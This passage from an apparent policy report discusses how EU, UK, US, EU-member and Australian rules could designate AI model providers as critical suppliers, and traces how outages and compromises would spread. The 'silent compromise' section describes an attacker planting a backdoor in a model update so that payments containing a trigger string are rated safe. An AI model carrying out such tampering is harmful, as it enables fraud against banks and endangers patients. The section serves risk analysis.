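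The cloud company's count may not change either, because a bank counts once however many services it buys. If the company already supplies those 400 banks with storage for critical functions, they are already in its total, and nobody's figures show their new dependence on Larkfield.

The European Commission wrote in the regulation's preamble that supervisors should also assess the subcontractors of technology suppliers and designate them where appropriate. One of the step 2 tests concerns the service provided "ultimately" by the same supplier, which seems to include services provided through an intermediary. In another, supervisors consider whether a supplier depends on the same subcontractors as other suppliers.

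These provisions give only limited support to the case for designating Larkfield. The preamble to an EU law explains the rules but isn't binding by itself, and the regulation sets no separate thresholds for subcontractors. Larkfield would therefore have to pass the same step 1 tests as any other supplier. To apply those tests, supervisors would need to trace its indirect customers, which depends on what banks record in their registers of contracts. The test on shared subcontractors applies to suppliers that have already passed step 1. If three cloud companies all relied on Larkfield, that would strengthen the case for designating the cloud companies.

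Larkfield may not even be a subcontractor. If the cloud company licenses a copy of Larkfield's model and runs it on its own machines, Larkfield provides no continuing service when a bank sends a request. A lawyer could argue that Larkfield is more like an author whose book the cloud company prints. But a developer that keeps updating the model and helps fix its faults looks much more like a service provider.

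A firm that both develops models and runs a cloud business avoids this problem. Supervisors assess a corporate group as one supplier, so a bank that uses Google's model on Google's cloud counts towards Google. A bank that uses Larkfield's model on Google's cloud also counts towards Google. The group rule is sensible because it stops a supplier from staying under 10% by spreading its customers among subsidiaries. But under this rule, two developers with equally important models can get opposite results because one of them owns data centres.

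### The UK's test

The UK test is much shorter. It is in a chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 headed *Critical third parties*, which Parliament added in 2023. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could destabilise the UK financial system or damage confidence in it. Before reaching that view it must consider two factors:

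- how much the services matter to the delivery of essential activities, by anyone and anywhere
- how many financial firms the supplier serves, and of what type.

"Essential" here means essential to the UK economy or the financial system. The Treasury can therefore consider effects outside finance, but it can't designate a supplier on those grounds alone. For example, it couldn't use this law to designate a model developer whose failure would close hospitals but not affect banks.

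The Act sets no percentage thresholds, and substitutability isn't one of its two factors. The Treasury could designate Larkfield based on the 45% of bank assets. Larkfield would no doubt reply that most of its customers could leave easily. The Treasury would have to consider that argument, but it would not be decisive, whereas in the EU it is.

Before designating a supplier, the Treasury must consult the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority, though it can designate a supplier that these regulators have not recommended. It must also write to the supplier and consider its reply. The Treasury usually allows about three months for that reply and expects to decide within another three. It designates a supplier by making regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates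 or approves.

The Treasury designates a whole supplier but tells it which services count as material. Nothing has to become public until the regulations appear. If the Treasury decides against designation, it writes to the supplier and the process ends, so outsiders may never learn that the supplier was considered. The regulators can later recommend that the Treasury remove a designation.

As in the EU, indirect supply complicates designation. The Treasury may designate only a person "who provides services to" financial firms. A developer with a single bank as a direct customer meets that condition, but the Treasury's opinion must concern the services the developer provides to financial firms. The Act doesn't make clear whether these include a model that reaches a bank through two other companies. If the Treasury considered only direct contracts, it would understate the importance of a developer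 that supplies financial firms mostly through other companies.

### Comparison with bank scoring

| | Basel score for banks | EU test for suppliers | UK test for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | The bank itself | The supplier's customers | Regulators' evidence and the supplier's reply |
| Share of what | The total for a sample of large banks | All financial firms in a category | No set measure |
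| Can strength on one measure offset weakness on another? | Yes | No | The Treasury decides |
| Role of substitutability | 20% of the score, with a cap | Compulsory test | Not among the stated factors |
| Role of judgement | Can add or move a bank, rarely | Can reject a supplier that passed step 1, but not rescue one that failed | Decides the matter |
| Result | A score and a bucket | On the list or not | On the list or not |

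In an industry with few firms, the EU percentages are more informative than shares calculated with the Basel formula would be. Suppose five AI developers each supply 40% of banks, which is possible because a bank can use several. Under the EU method each has 40%, and this stays the same if a sixth developer appears. Under the Basel formula the shares must add up to 100%, so each would have 20%, and a sixth developer would make the other five seem less important even if banks depended on them as much as before.

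The EU method does not measure how critical a supplier is. A supplier to 11% of banks and a supplier to 90% get the same result if both pass the other tests, while a supplier to 9.9% is not designated. The preamble does not explain why the threshold is 10% rather than 5% or 20%. Basel's surcharges also rise in steps, but a bank that narrowly misses one bucket still falls into the next one down.

The two systems treat substitutability in almost opposite ways. The Basel Committee capped its influence, so a bank's high scores elsewhere can make up for a low substitutability score. The same would apply to Larkfield if it were scored that way. The Commission made substitutability a compulsory criterion, so a supplier that banks can easily replace stays off the list no matter how many use it.

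The EU approach may be harder to manipulate. A bank can cancel contracts in December to lower its own score, but a supplier would have to lose customers or make itself easier to leave, which is what supervisors want. The customers' answers are less reliable, because a bank that describes a supplier as irreplaceable admits a weakness to its own supervisor and may prefer to report that leaving would only be difficult.

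The UK and EU supplier tests avoid the unannounced change of approach that helped to undo the MetLife designation in the United States. The UK Act requires the Treasury to consider what a failure "could" do, and the EU rules start by assuming that the service has failed. A supplier in either place would struggle to argue that regulators should have estimated its chance of failing.

### The firms on the two lists

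The EU supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply. They collected financial firms' contract registers, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and gave the likely candidates a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19 companies, Reuters reported in *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

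The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* sorts most of them by type:

- cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle
- consultancies and IT contractors: Accenture, Capgemini and Tata
- data centre operators: Colt and Equinix
- software and IT services firms: IBM, Kyndryl and SAP
- others: Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, Fidelity and LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group).

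The Fidelity on the list is the banking and payments software company Fidelity National Information Services, not the fund manager. The other three are the data centre operator InterXion, the IT services company NTT Data and the telecoms company Orange.

Four of the 19 companies, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, develop general-purpose models, but they are presumably on the list because of cloud and IT services that banks have used for years. The list includes many consultancies and long-established software firms, which fits a test that favors suppliers their customers would find hard to leave.

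The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). The government named the first four companies 18 months later, on 10 July 2026, and Wraight reported five more on 17 November.

| Designated company | What it mainly supplies to finance | Date | Does its group develop general-purpose AI models? |
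|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 | Yes |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and software | July 2026 | Yes |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 | No |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software | November 2026 | No |
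| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | November 2026 | No, though it has trained a language model for finance |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software | November 2026 | No |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing of trades and investor communications | November 2026 | No |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payments processing | November 2026 | No |

Three of the nine companies belong to groups that develop general-purpose models, but the Treasury designated their cloud subsidiaries, not the teams that train the models. Those subsidiaries also host models from other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If the regulators treat that hosting as a material service, they can ask Amazon how it would keep a model available to banks, but they can't use Amazon's designation to make Anthropic explain how it tests an update. The July announcement didn't list the material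 services, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulators' oversight covers AI hosting.

Five groups are on both lists: Amazon, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The other four UK companies specialise in finance, and two of them move payments. Form3, for instance, is far smaller than Microsoft and might well fall below the EU's 10% thresholds, but a failure that stopped payments at several banks could damage confidence within hours. A short statutory test lets the Treasury designate a small firm in a sensitive position, but it gives other firms little idea of whether they could be designated too.

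### Calls to designate AI developers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee published the replies on 16 April, and Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises them. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, but it made no promise about AI providers. The Bank of England rejected the MPs' description of its approach as "wait and see".

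Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, gave the Bank some credit but said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Computer Weekly reported. The Treasury designated the four cloud companies less than three months after it published its reply to the MPs. If it followed its usual six-month timetable, it already had the regulators' recommendations when it replied, so it may have seemed inactive partly because the process was confidential.

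With less than a month of 2026 left, the Treasury has done what the committee asked on cloud companies but not on AI developers. If it first wrote to a developer today, a decision would usually come around the middle of 2027. It doesn't announce such letters, so it may already have sent one. Wraight notes that the government expects the total number of designations to stay small, though the law sets no limit.

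EU financial supervisors first responded to advanced AI by putting the burden on banks. In the summer of 2026 they published a statement on the technology risks from frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. According to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the statement sets out what supervisors expect of financial firms and imposes no new legal duties on model developers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the supervisors also began asking some of the designated suppliers how they assess and reduce frontier AI risks. They could question a cloud company about a developer's model, but they had no such authority over the developer.

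That may change if the officials at the Paris conference on 2 December are right that specialist AI developers will probably qualify. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the framework. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reported that DORA could "eventually" reach them.

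DORA lets a supplier that isn't on its list of critical providers apply to join, although the supervisors would still assess it against DORA's criteria. A supplier might want designation because having a single overseer could reassure hundreds of bank customers who would otherwise each send their own questionnaire.

Andries and his colleagues can see the registers of contracts, so their expectation is better informed than an outsider's guess. But it is a forecast, and it implies that a developer will pass the test that Larkfield failed. The test requires at least 10% of the firms in some category to find the developer irreplaceable or very hard to leave. Growth alone could make this happen, because a developer that supplied half of all banks would need only one customer in five to feel locked in. It could also happen if banks let a model carry out long chains of work by itself, since they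 would have to rebuild and retest those processes before switching to another model.

The supervisors use the most recent data available in the year of the assessment, or the data they hold by 31 December of the previous year. They may therefore designate a developer in 2027 because of contracts that banks are signing and recording now.

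## Critical infrastructure lists and the EU AI Act's different meaning of systemic risk

The UK and EU rules for suppliers to financial firms would not cover an AI provider whose failure shut down hospitals or waterworks but did not affect banks. Governments protect those services through separate lists of critical infrastructure, usually by naming whole sectors, such as energy or health, and then identifying the companies, or sometimes the individual plants and computer systems, that matter most.

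Naming a sector does not designate any firm in it, and a sector can contain thousands of companies that hardly anyone would miss.

### The American lists

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services and information technology. Each sector has at least one lead agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads eight sectors. AI providers fit fairly naturally into the information technology sector.

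Section 9 of President Obama's February 2013 executive order on cybersecurity directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, the economy or national security. The resulting list names individual companies. The department notifies them confidentially, and they can ask it to reconsider.

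Section 9 also barred the Secretary from identifying "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". The department could therefore list a power company's control centre but not the software running in it. A general-purpose model sold by subscription looks very much like a commercial information technology product, so its provider could hardly get onto the list, even if every company already on it used that model.

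In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, proposed that the companies running the most vital systems accept extra security duties in return for more government help, including intelligence. Congress considered a version of this in 2022 but left it out of the final defence bill.

In National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024, President Biden told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations that own, operate or control infrastructure whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. This definition is close to the Basel Committee's idea of systemic importance and has no exemption for commercial technology. CISA could list an AI provider if it regarded the provider's models or data centres as critical infrastructure. But the memorandum set no numerical indicators, and a presidential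 memorandum can't by itself impose duties on private companies. Its main effect was to determine which organisations federal agencies would help first.

The Trump administration ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025. It also scrapped the framework under which agencies and infrastructure companies worked together, which drew a backlash from experts and operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). The framework's July 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. CISA could therefore bring in an AI provider without waiting for a president to create a new sector.

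In November 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. According to Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, a government working group identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then reviewed five to six years of intelligence on what hostile hackers seemed to value, such as the networks where they had already gained a foothold, and chose the companies that appeared in both exercises. It is unclear whether this selection replaces the 2024 list.

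This mixes importance with the chance of attack, which the Basel method keeps apart. It is a sensible way to decide whom to talk to first, but as a measure of importance it would leave out a vital company that attackers hadn't yet noticed. It may also underrate AI providers, because few infrastructure operators used general-purpose models five or six years ago, and the older intelligence probably understates how much attackers care about them today.

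An AI provider could still enter the talks as another organization's supplier. Andersen gave the example of a port, where CISA would speak to the operator and to the energy and telecommunications companies it relies on. According to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), the plan gives special attention to dependence on third parties but mentions AI only briefly.

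### The proposal for an AI sector

In August 2026 ARI called on the president to make AI the seventeenth sector. Its definition of the sector is broad, covering model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The case rests on a test that CISA proposed in 2021 for recognising new sectors:

- the sector provides a common function to the economy, government or society
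- disrupting it would have a debilitating effect
- existing rules do not adequately manage its risks
- it would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

ARI's evidence is weakest on the debilitating effect. It cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. That doesn't show how much harm losing AI would do, since an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot can go back to writing them by hand. ARI argues more persuasively that there is a gap in the rules, because no US agency oversees model developers the way the Federal Communications Commission oversees satellite communications.

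Biden's 2024 memorandum had already left out two candidate sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology, such as biotechnology). Officials said that space was so ingrained in many sectors that a separate space sector didn't make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that AI has no adequate regulator and faces threats that other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make a model work). This answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space, because ARI itself argues that AI is now part of nearly every other sector, and officials rejected space for that reason.

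Two former officials raised practical objections in CyberScoop. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. ARI favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more say over AI under President Trump. Hayden also thought the government might cover the most advanced models through an existing sector such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, warned that the 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so adding another might achieve little. He still expects the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

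Besides a lead agency, the new sector would get intelligence estimates and incident-reporting rules. ARI also lists identifying "AI-specific Systemically Important Entities" as a task, the only part of the plan that would single out firms. It suggests classifying AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them and how much harm they could do. It sets no thresholds, and the classification does not include how many operators depend on a provider.

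### The UK's power over critical suppliers

UK regulators may soon be able to designate individual suppliers outside finance, whatever the supplier's sector. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would give them this power by amending the 2018 rules on the computer systems of energy networks, water companies, hospitals and transport operators. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls the bill the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade.

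MPs passed the Bill on 16 June 2026 and the Lords examined it in committee in September, according to the UK Parliament website. The law firm Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers* expects the Bill to become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines likely in 2028. Pinsent Masons has reported a warning that implementation could continue into 2029.

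Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a supplier that meets all of these conditions:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, or to a regulated cloud company or IT contractor
- it relies on computer systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society.

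The government's examples of critical suppliers include firms that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to a water company, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. The test sets no minimum company size or number of customers, so a small firm that supplies one large water company could meet it. A minister told MPs that around 11,000 IT contractors were active in the UK in 2023 and that the Bill's general rules would cover only 1,500 to 1,700 of them. The minister added that regulators could still designate the smaller ones as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

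An AI provider could therefore qualify even without selling directly to a hospital. If a developer's model reaches hospitals through a cloud company and a software vendor, a regulator could designate the developer because it directly supplies the cloud company, which is itself regulated.

The type of failure would also matter. A cloud company that runs its own copy of the model could keep operating during an outage at the developer, so the regulator's case for designation would rest mainly on the risk of a security compromise. The test does not cover insolvency or withdrawal well, because neither is an incident affecting the provider's computer systems.

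*UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that some peers criticised the Bill's treatment of AI in a July Lords debate, saying it had an "AI-shaped hole". A probing amendment tabled in August, on the UK Parliament list, was meant to establish whether the Bill's term "relevant digital service" covers large language models and chatbots. If it did, large AI providers would face the general rules without a regulator having to designate them.

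The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation. Either way, the amendment seems aimed at harm that AI causes, rather than at what happens to a hospital when a model is unavailable.

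### EU and Australian lists

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, one of two relevant EU directives from 2022, required each member state to identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026 in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Governments must assess how significant the disruption would be if an entity's service were interrupted, using factors listed in the directive. Most of these factors have a counterpart in the Basel scores for banks.

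| Factor in the directive | Closest Basel category |
|---|---|
| Number of users who rely on the service | Size |
| How far other sectors depend on it | Interconnectedness |
| The entity's market share | Size |
| The area an incident could affect, including across borders | Cross-border activity |
| Whether alternatives are available | Substitutability |
| How severe and how long the effects would be | None |

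So legislators have already adopted criteria for infrastructure that resemble those for banks, though without weights or a formula. The directive doesn't list model developers among the entities a government can identify. Its digital infrastructure sector covers cloud companies, data centres and internet exchanges, and even for those it leaves most duties to other laws. A country could list Google because of its cloud business, but probably could not list a firm that only develops models.

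The other directive, NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties mostly by size, covering firms of certain types that have, roughly, at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. These types include cloud services, which the directive's preamble says include software delivered over the internet, so many AI providers may already be covered. Because the test is based on a provider's size rather than how much others rely on it, a developer with 30 staff whose model is used by half the country's hospitals would normally fall outside. Governments can bring in small firms in exceptional cases, for example if one is the country's only provider of an essential service. NIS2 also lets member states and the Commission jointly assess the security of a critical technology supply chain, which could allow them to examine AI models without listing any firm.

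Australia designates assets rather than firms. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the minister can privately declare a critical infrastructure asset to be a "system of national significance". The minister must consider how a serious impact on the asset would affect the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and how other critical assets depend on it. The government can then require the asset's operator to prepare incident plans, run exercises or have its systems checked for vulnerabilities.

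The minister can choose only from assets that already count as critical infrastructure. These include certain commercial data storage and processing systems that handle important data for governments or other critical operators. A service that runs a model on a power company's operational data might qualify. A model file that the power company downloads and runs on its own machines fits this category much less easily.

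### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI across the economy, uses the phrase "systemic risk" in another sense. Article 51 applies it to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is that such a model could cause harm or help people cause it, for example by designing a weapon or attacking computer networks, and that the harm could spread through the products built on the model. Unlike a bank, which is systemically important because of what would happen if it stopped working, a model can pose a systemic risk under the Act while working as its developer intended.

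Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer could cross this threshold before it has any customers. For example, 10,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would together do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach it in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception.

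The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training data and test results, but others concern its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end users is also a criterion. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the Commission could perhaps classify a model largely on its reach.

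### A capable model and an embedded one

Two hypothetical firms illustrate how far the two meanings can differ. Calder has trained one of the most capable models in the world and sells it to 12 research institutes. Fenwick has a modest model that summarises alarms for staff in the control rooms of power grids and water networks. Fenwick sells it directly to 60 of the 100 largest control rooms in its country.

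| | Calder | Fenwick |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Business users | 12 | 60 |
| Above the AI Act's training threshold? | Yes | No, 20 times too small |
| At least 10,000 business users? | No | No |
| If the model stops | 12 research projects run late | Staff in 60 control rooms read the raw alarms themselves |
| If a bad update corrupts the model | The institutes may get wrong results | Staff in 60 control rooms may miss an urgent alarm on the same night |
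| Would it meet the UK critical supplier test? | Probably not | Quite possibly |

The Act's presumption covers Calder but not Fenwick, while a list based on dependence would do the opposite. The EU has good reason to watch Calder, because anyone who stole its model could do great damage with it, but no power or water company would be affected if Calder closed.

Annex XIII's count of business users wouldn't capture Fenwick either, because Fenwick could sell to every large control room in Europe and stay far below 10,000. The annex counts all business users equally, whatever they use the model for, so a model that 12,000 shops and hairdressers use to write advertisements would pass the threshold.

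The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems come closer. These systems include safety components used in running electricity or water supplies, and their makers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Fenwick's alarm summaries might fall under these rules. But the rules apply to each system in the same way whether one control room uses it or 60, so they don't measure the danger that all 60 go wrong together.

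The two notions currently overlap for the biggest developers, because many operators want the most capable models. A regulator looking for critical AI providers could reasonably start with the developers of models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. It would then have to remove the developers that critical infrastructure doesn't depend on, and add the providers that it does depend on but whose models the Act doesn't classify this way. Both steps require knowing which operators use each model and for what.

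## Interconnectedness: how an outage or a compromise would spread

Banks are interconnected mainly because they owe each other money, so the Basel indicators for interconnectedness are sums of money. An AI provider's links to its users are mostly operational. A bank, hospital or power company needs a model's output for some of its work, and that work stops or goes wrong when the provider fails. In *AI and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues list interconnectedness among five sources of systemic risk in finance and warn that a small number of AI providers could become "single points of failure".

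Firms that share a financial loss each bear only part of it, but a software fault reaches every firm in full. If a bank fails owing £100 million in equal parts to ten lenders, each lender can lose at most £10 million and may have enough capital to bear it. If a developer sends a faulty update to ten banks, all ten get the whole fault.

### Direct, indirect and financial links

Larkfield, the invented developer, has direct links to 200 EU banks, and another 400 use a copy of its model that a cloud company runs. Suppose 150 hospitals also buy patient-records software from a vendor whose program sends requests to Larkfield's servers. Larkfield is a fourth party to the hospitals and to those 400 banks, but the hospitals need its servers to be running continuously, while the banks need only its updates.

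AI developers also have financial links to cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders, and these look much more like the links between banks. Anthropic's are unusually well documented. Amazon supplies it with computing power and owns part of it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report for $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility from Amazon that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The news site Forkast puts Anthropic's rent for a SpaceX data centre at about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A special-purpose company also buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company's lenders rely on the credit of the chipmaker Broadcom rather than on Anthropic's.

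If Anthropic ran out of money, SpaceX would lose a very large tenant, Broadcom might have to cover the lenders' losses, and Amazon would lose both a customer and an investment. Banks are also exposed. In a further deal, which involves a seven-month-old startup, JPMorgan has issued a $1.3 billion letter of credit, a promise to pay if someone else doesn't. JPMorgan earns more than $50 billion a year and could easily absorb that loss. Smaller investors could not always absorb theirs. Cape Fear Advisors found one fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

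These links matter for insolvency. They reveal almost nothing about what happens to a hospital when a model stops answering.

### A three-day outage

Suppose a fire stops Larkfield's servers at nine on a Monday morning, and repairs take three days.

Within seconds, software at the 200 directly connected banks starts receiving error messages. At the 150 hospitals, a box that normally shows a summary of the patient's history stays blank. The hospitals call the records vendor, which traces the fault to Larkfield by mid-morning. The 400 banks that use the cloud company's copy see no disruption.

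The damage then depends on what each operator used the model for. Doctors who lose a summary can read the notes, so clinics run late but stay open. At a bank that uses the model to review suspicious payments, managers have to choose between holding the payments and releasing them unchecked. If the model normally clears 10,000 flagged payments a day and staff can check only 2,500, a bank that holds the rest has 22,500 payments waiting after three days. A bank that releases them gives fraudsters three days in which most flagged payments go through unchecked.

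Held payments affect firms that have never used Larkfield. A shop that hasn't received its takings can't pay its supplier, and a bank that was expecting money may have to borrow to make its own payments. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, cite an analysis of large-value payments between US banks, in which an attack that impaired the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. So an operational failure that lasts long enough at a few busy banks can become the kind of failure that bank regulators already measure.

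Meanwhile, many of the 200 banks switch to a rival developer, whose service may slow down under the extra load. A forced withdrawal would start the same way, but with no date for restoring service. According to Fortune (2026), the US defence department took about three months to move two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

### A silent compromise

Suppose the data centre is fine, but an attacker gets into the system Larkfield uses to release updates. The attacker alters the next version so that the model rates a payment as safe whenever its description contains a particular string of characters. Larkfield's tests don't include that string, so the update passes.

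The new version goes live on Larkfield's servers that night, and the 200 banks and 150 hospitals start using it automatically. A week later the cloud company loads it too, so the update also reaches the other 400 banks, which the outage did not affect because their copy of the model ran elsewhere.

Thieves then send payments that contain the string. Each bank loses perhaps £40,000 a day more than usual, which looks like a bad month. Together the 600 banks lose £24 million a day, but nobody is adding up the figures. The model responds promptly throughout, so every status page is green. Shelby observes that a bank that defines its tolerance for disruption only in hours would record no breach of it, since the service never went down.

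After thirty days, an analyst at one bank spots the string. All 600 banks, this time including the 400 cloud customers, now have to stop using the model until Larkfield can show which version is clean. The banks must also recheck what the model has already approved, which is roughly 150 million decisions at 10,000 payments a day.

For the hospitals, a faulty summary would be a bigger risk than a missing one. A blank summary is harmless if the doctor can open the notes, but one that leaves out an allergy might harm the patient. A regulator that asks only which activities would stop without the model would leave hospital summaries off its list of critical functions and miss this risk.

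Harm also builds faster when the model can act without a person's approval. Someone has a chance to object to advice the model drafts, but if it can release payments or change settings itself, its mistakes take effect as soon as it makes them.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon

The closest real example of a bad update spreading this way is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so its crash brought down the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

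The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 stopped critical functions. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, emergency phone lines failed in several American states, and many family doctors in England couldn't open patient records. The cloud insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, so market share would have been a poor guide to the damage. It mattered much more that the machines belonged to airlines and hospitals, that Falcon had deep access to them, and that the file went to every customer at once. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon to avoid this kind of accident, but the setting didn't apply to configuration files. CrowdStrike was lucky that the fault crashed computers, because a crash is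 impossible to overlook. A file that quietly stopped Falcon from detecting attacks could have stayed in place for weeks.

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began when two parts of an automated system in Amazon's Virginia data centres clashed and deleted the internet address of a widely used database service. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but other services that relied on the database had backed up or broken, and it took about fifteen hours to get everything back to normal. Customers elsewhere were also affected because some of Amazon's worldwide functions ran from Virginia. In Britain, Lloyds and Halifax suffered outages, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. People couldn't get into their accounts, but there were no reports that the national payment systems stopped.

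### Outages at AI providers

Outages at AI providers have been frequent and mostly short. One of the longest came in June 2025, when a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers returned errors for more than ten hours. In January 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a problem for over 30 hours, according to the monitoring firm IsDown, but it affected only that model.

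ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the model from SpaceX's AI division, all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI's trouble began about 80 minutes later, and all three companies had recovered by shortly after ten. SpaceX blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre, so SpaceX's outage may well have taken down a competitor's model.

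Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT shared a cause. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error. Some users guessed that people had switched from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which fits the timing but not OpenAI's explanation. An outside regulator would struggle to decide between these accounts because providers' public notices often give no cause. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) reports only that the company investigated and resolved a 31-minute failure in February 2026.

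On 23 November 2026, errors affected at least five Claude models at once for over an hour, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). An operator whose backup plan was to switch from one of these models to another would have had no working backup.

None of these accounts describes a hospital, bank or power company losing a critical function. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, recorded thousands of affected users on 3 September and no physical harm (OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026)). This is mildly reassuring, but operators have little reason to publicise such failures, and a three-hour outage doesn't show what would happen if one lasted into a third day.

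Ordinary IT failures have done more damage. In November 2026 a communications breakdown at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft for hours, and a Microsoft outage took down email and the company's AI assistant. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, trace that month's failures to routine updates, security patches and malfunctions. They add that AI may be contributing indirectly, because AI tools are finding so many security holes that companies are rushing out fixes that cause new glitches.

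### Security breaches and wrong answers

There is no public record of an attacker corrupting the model a major developer serves to its customers, though some known breaches came close.

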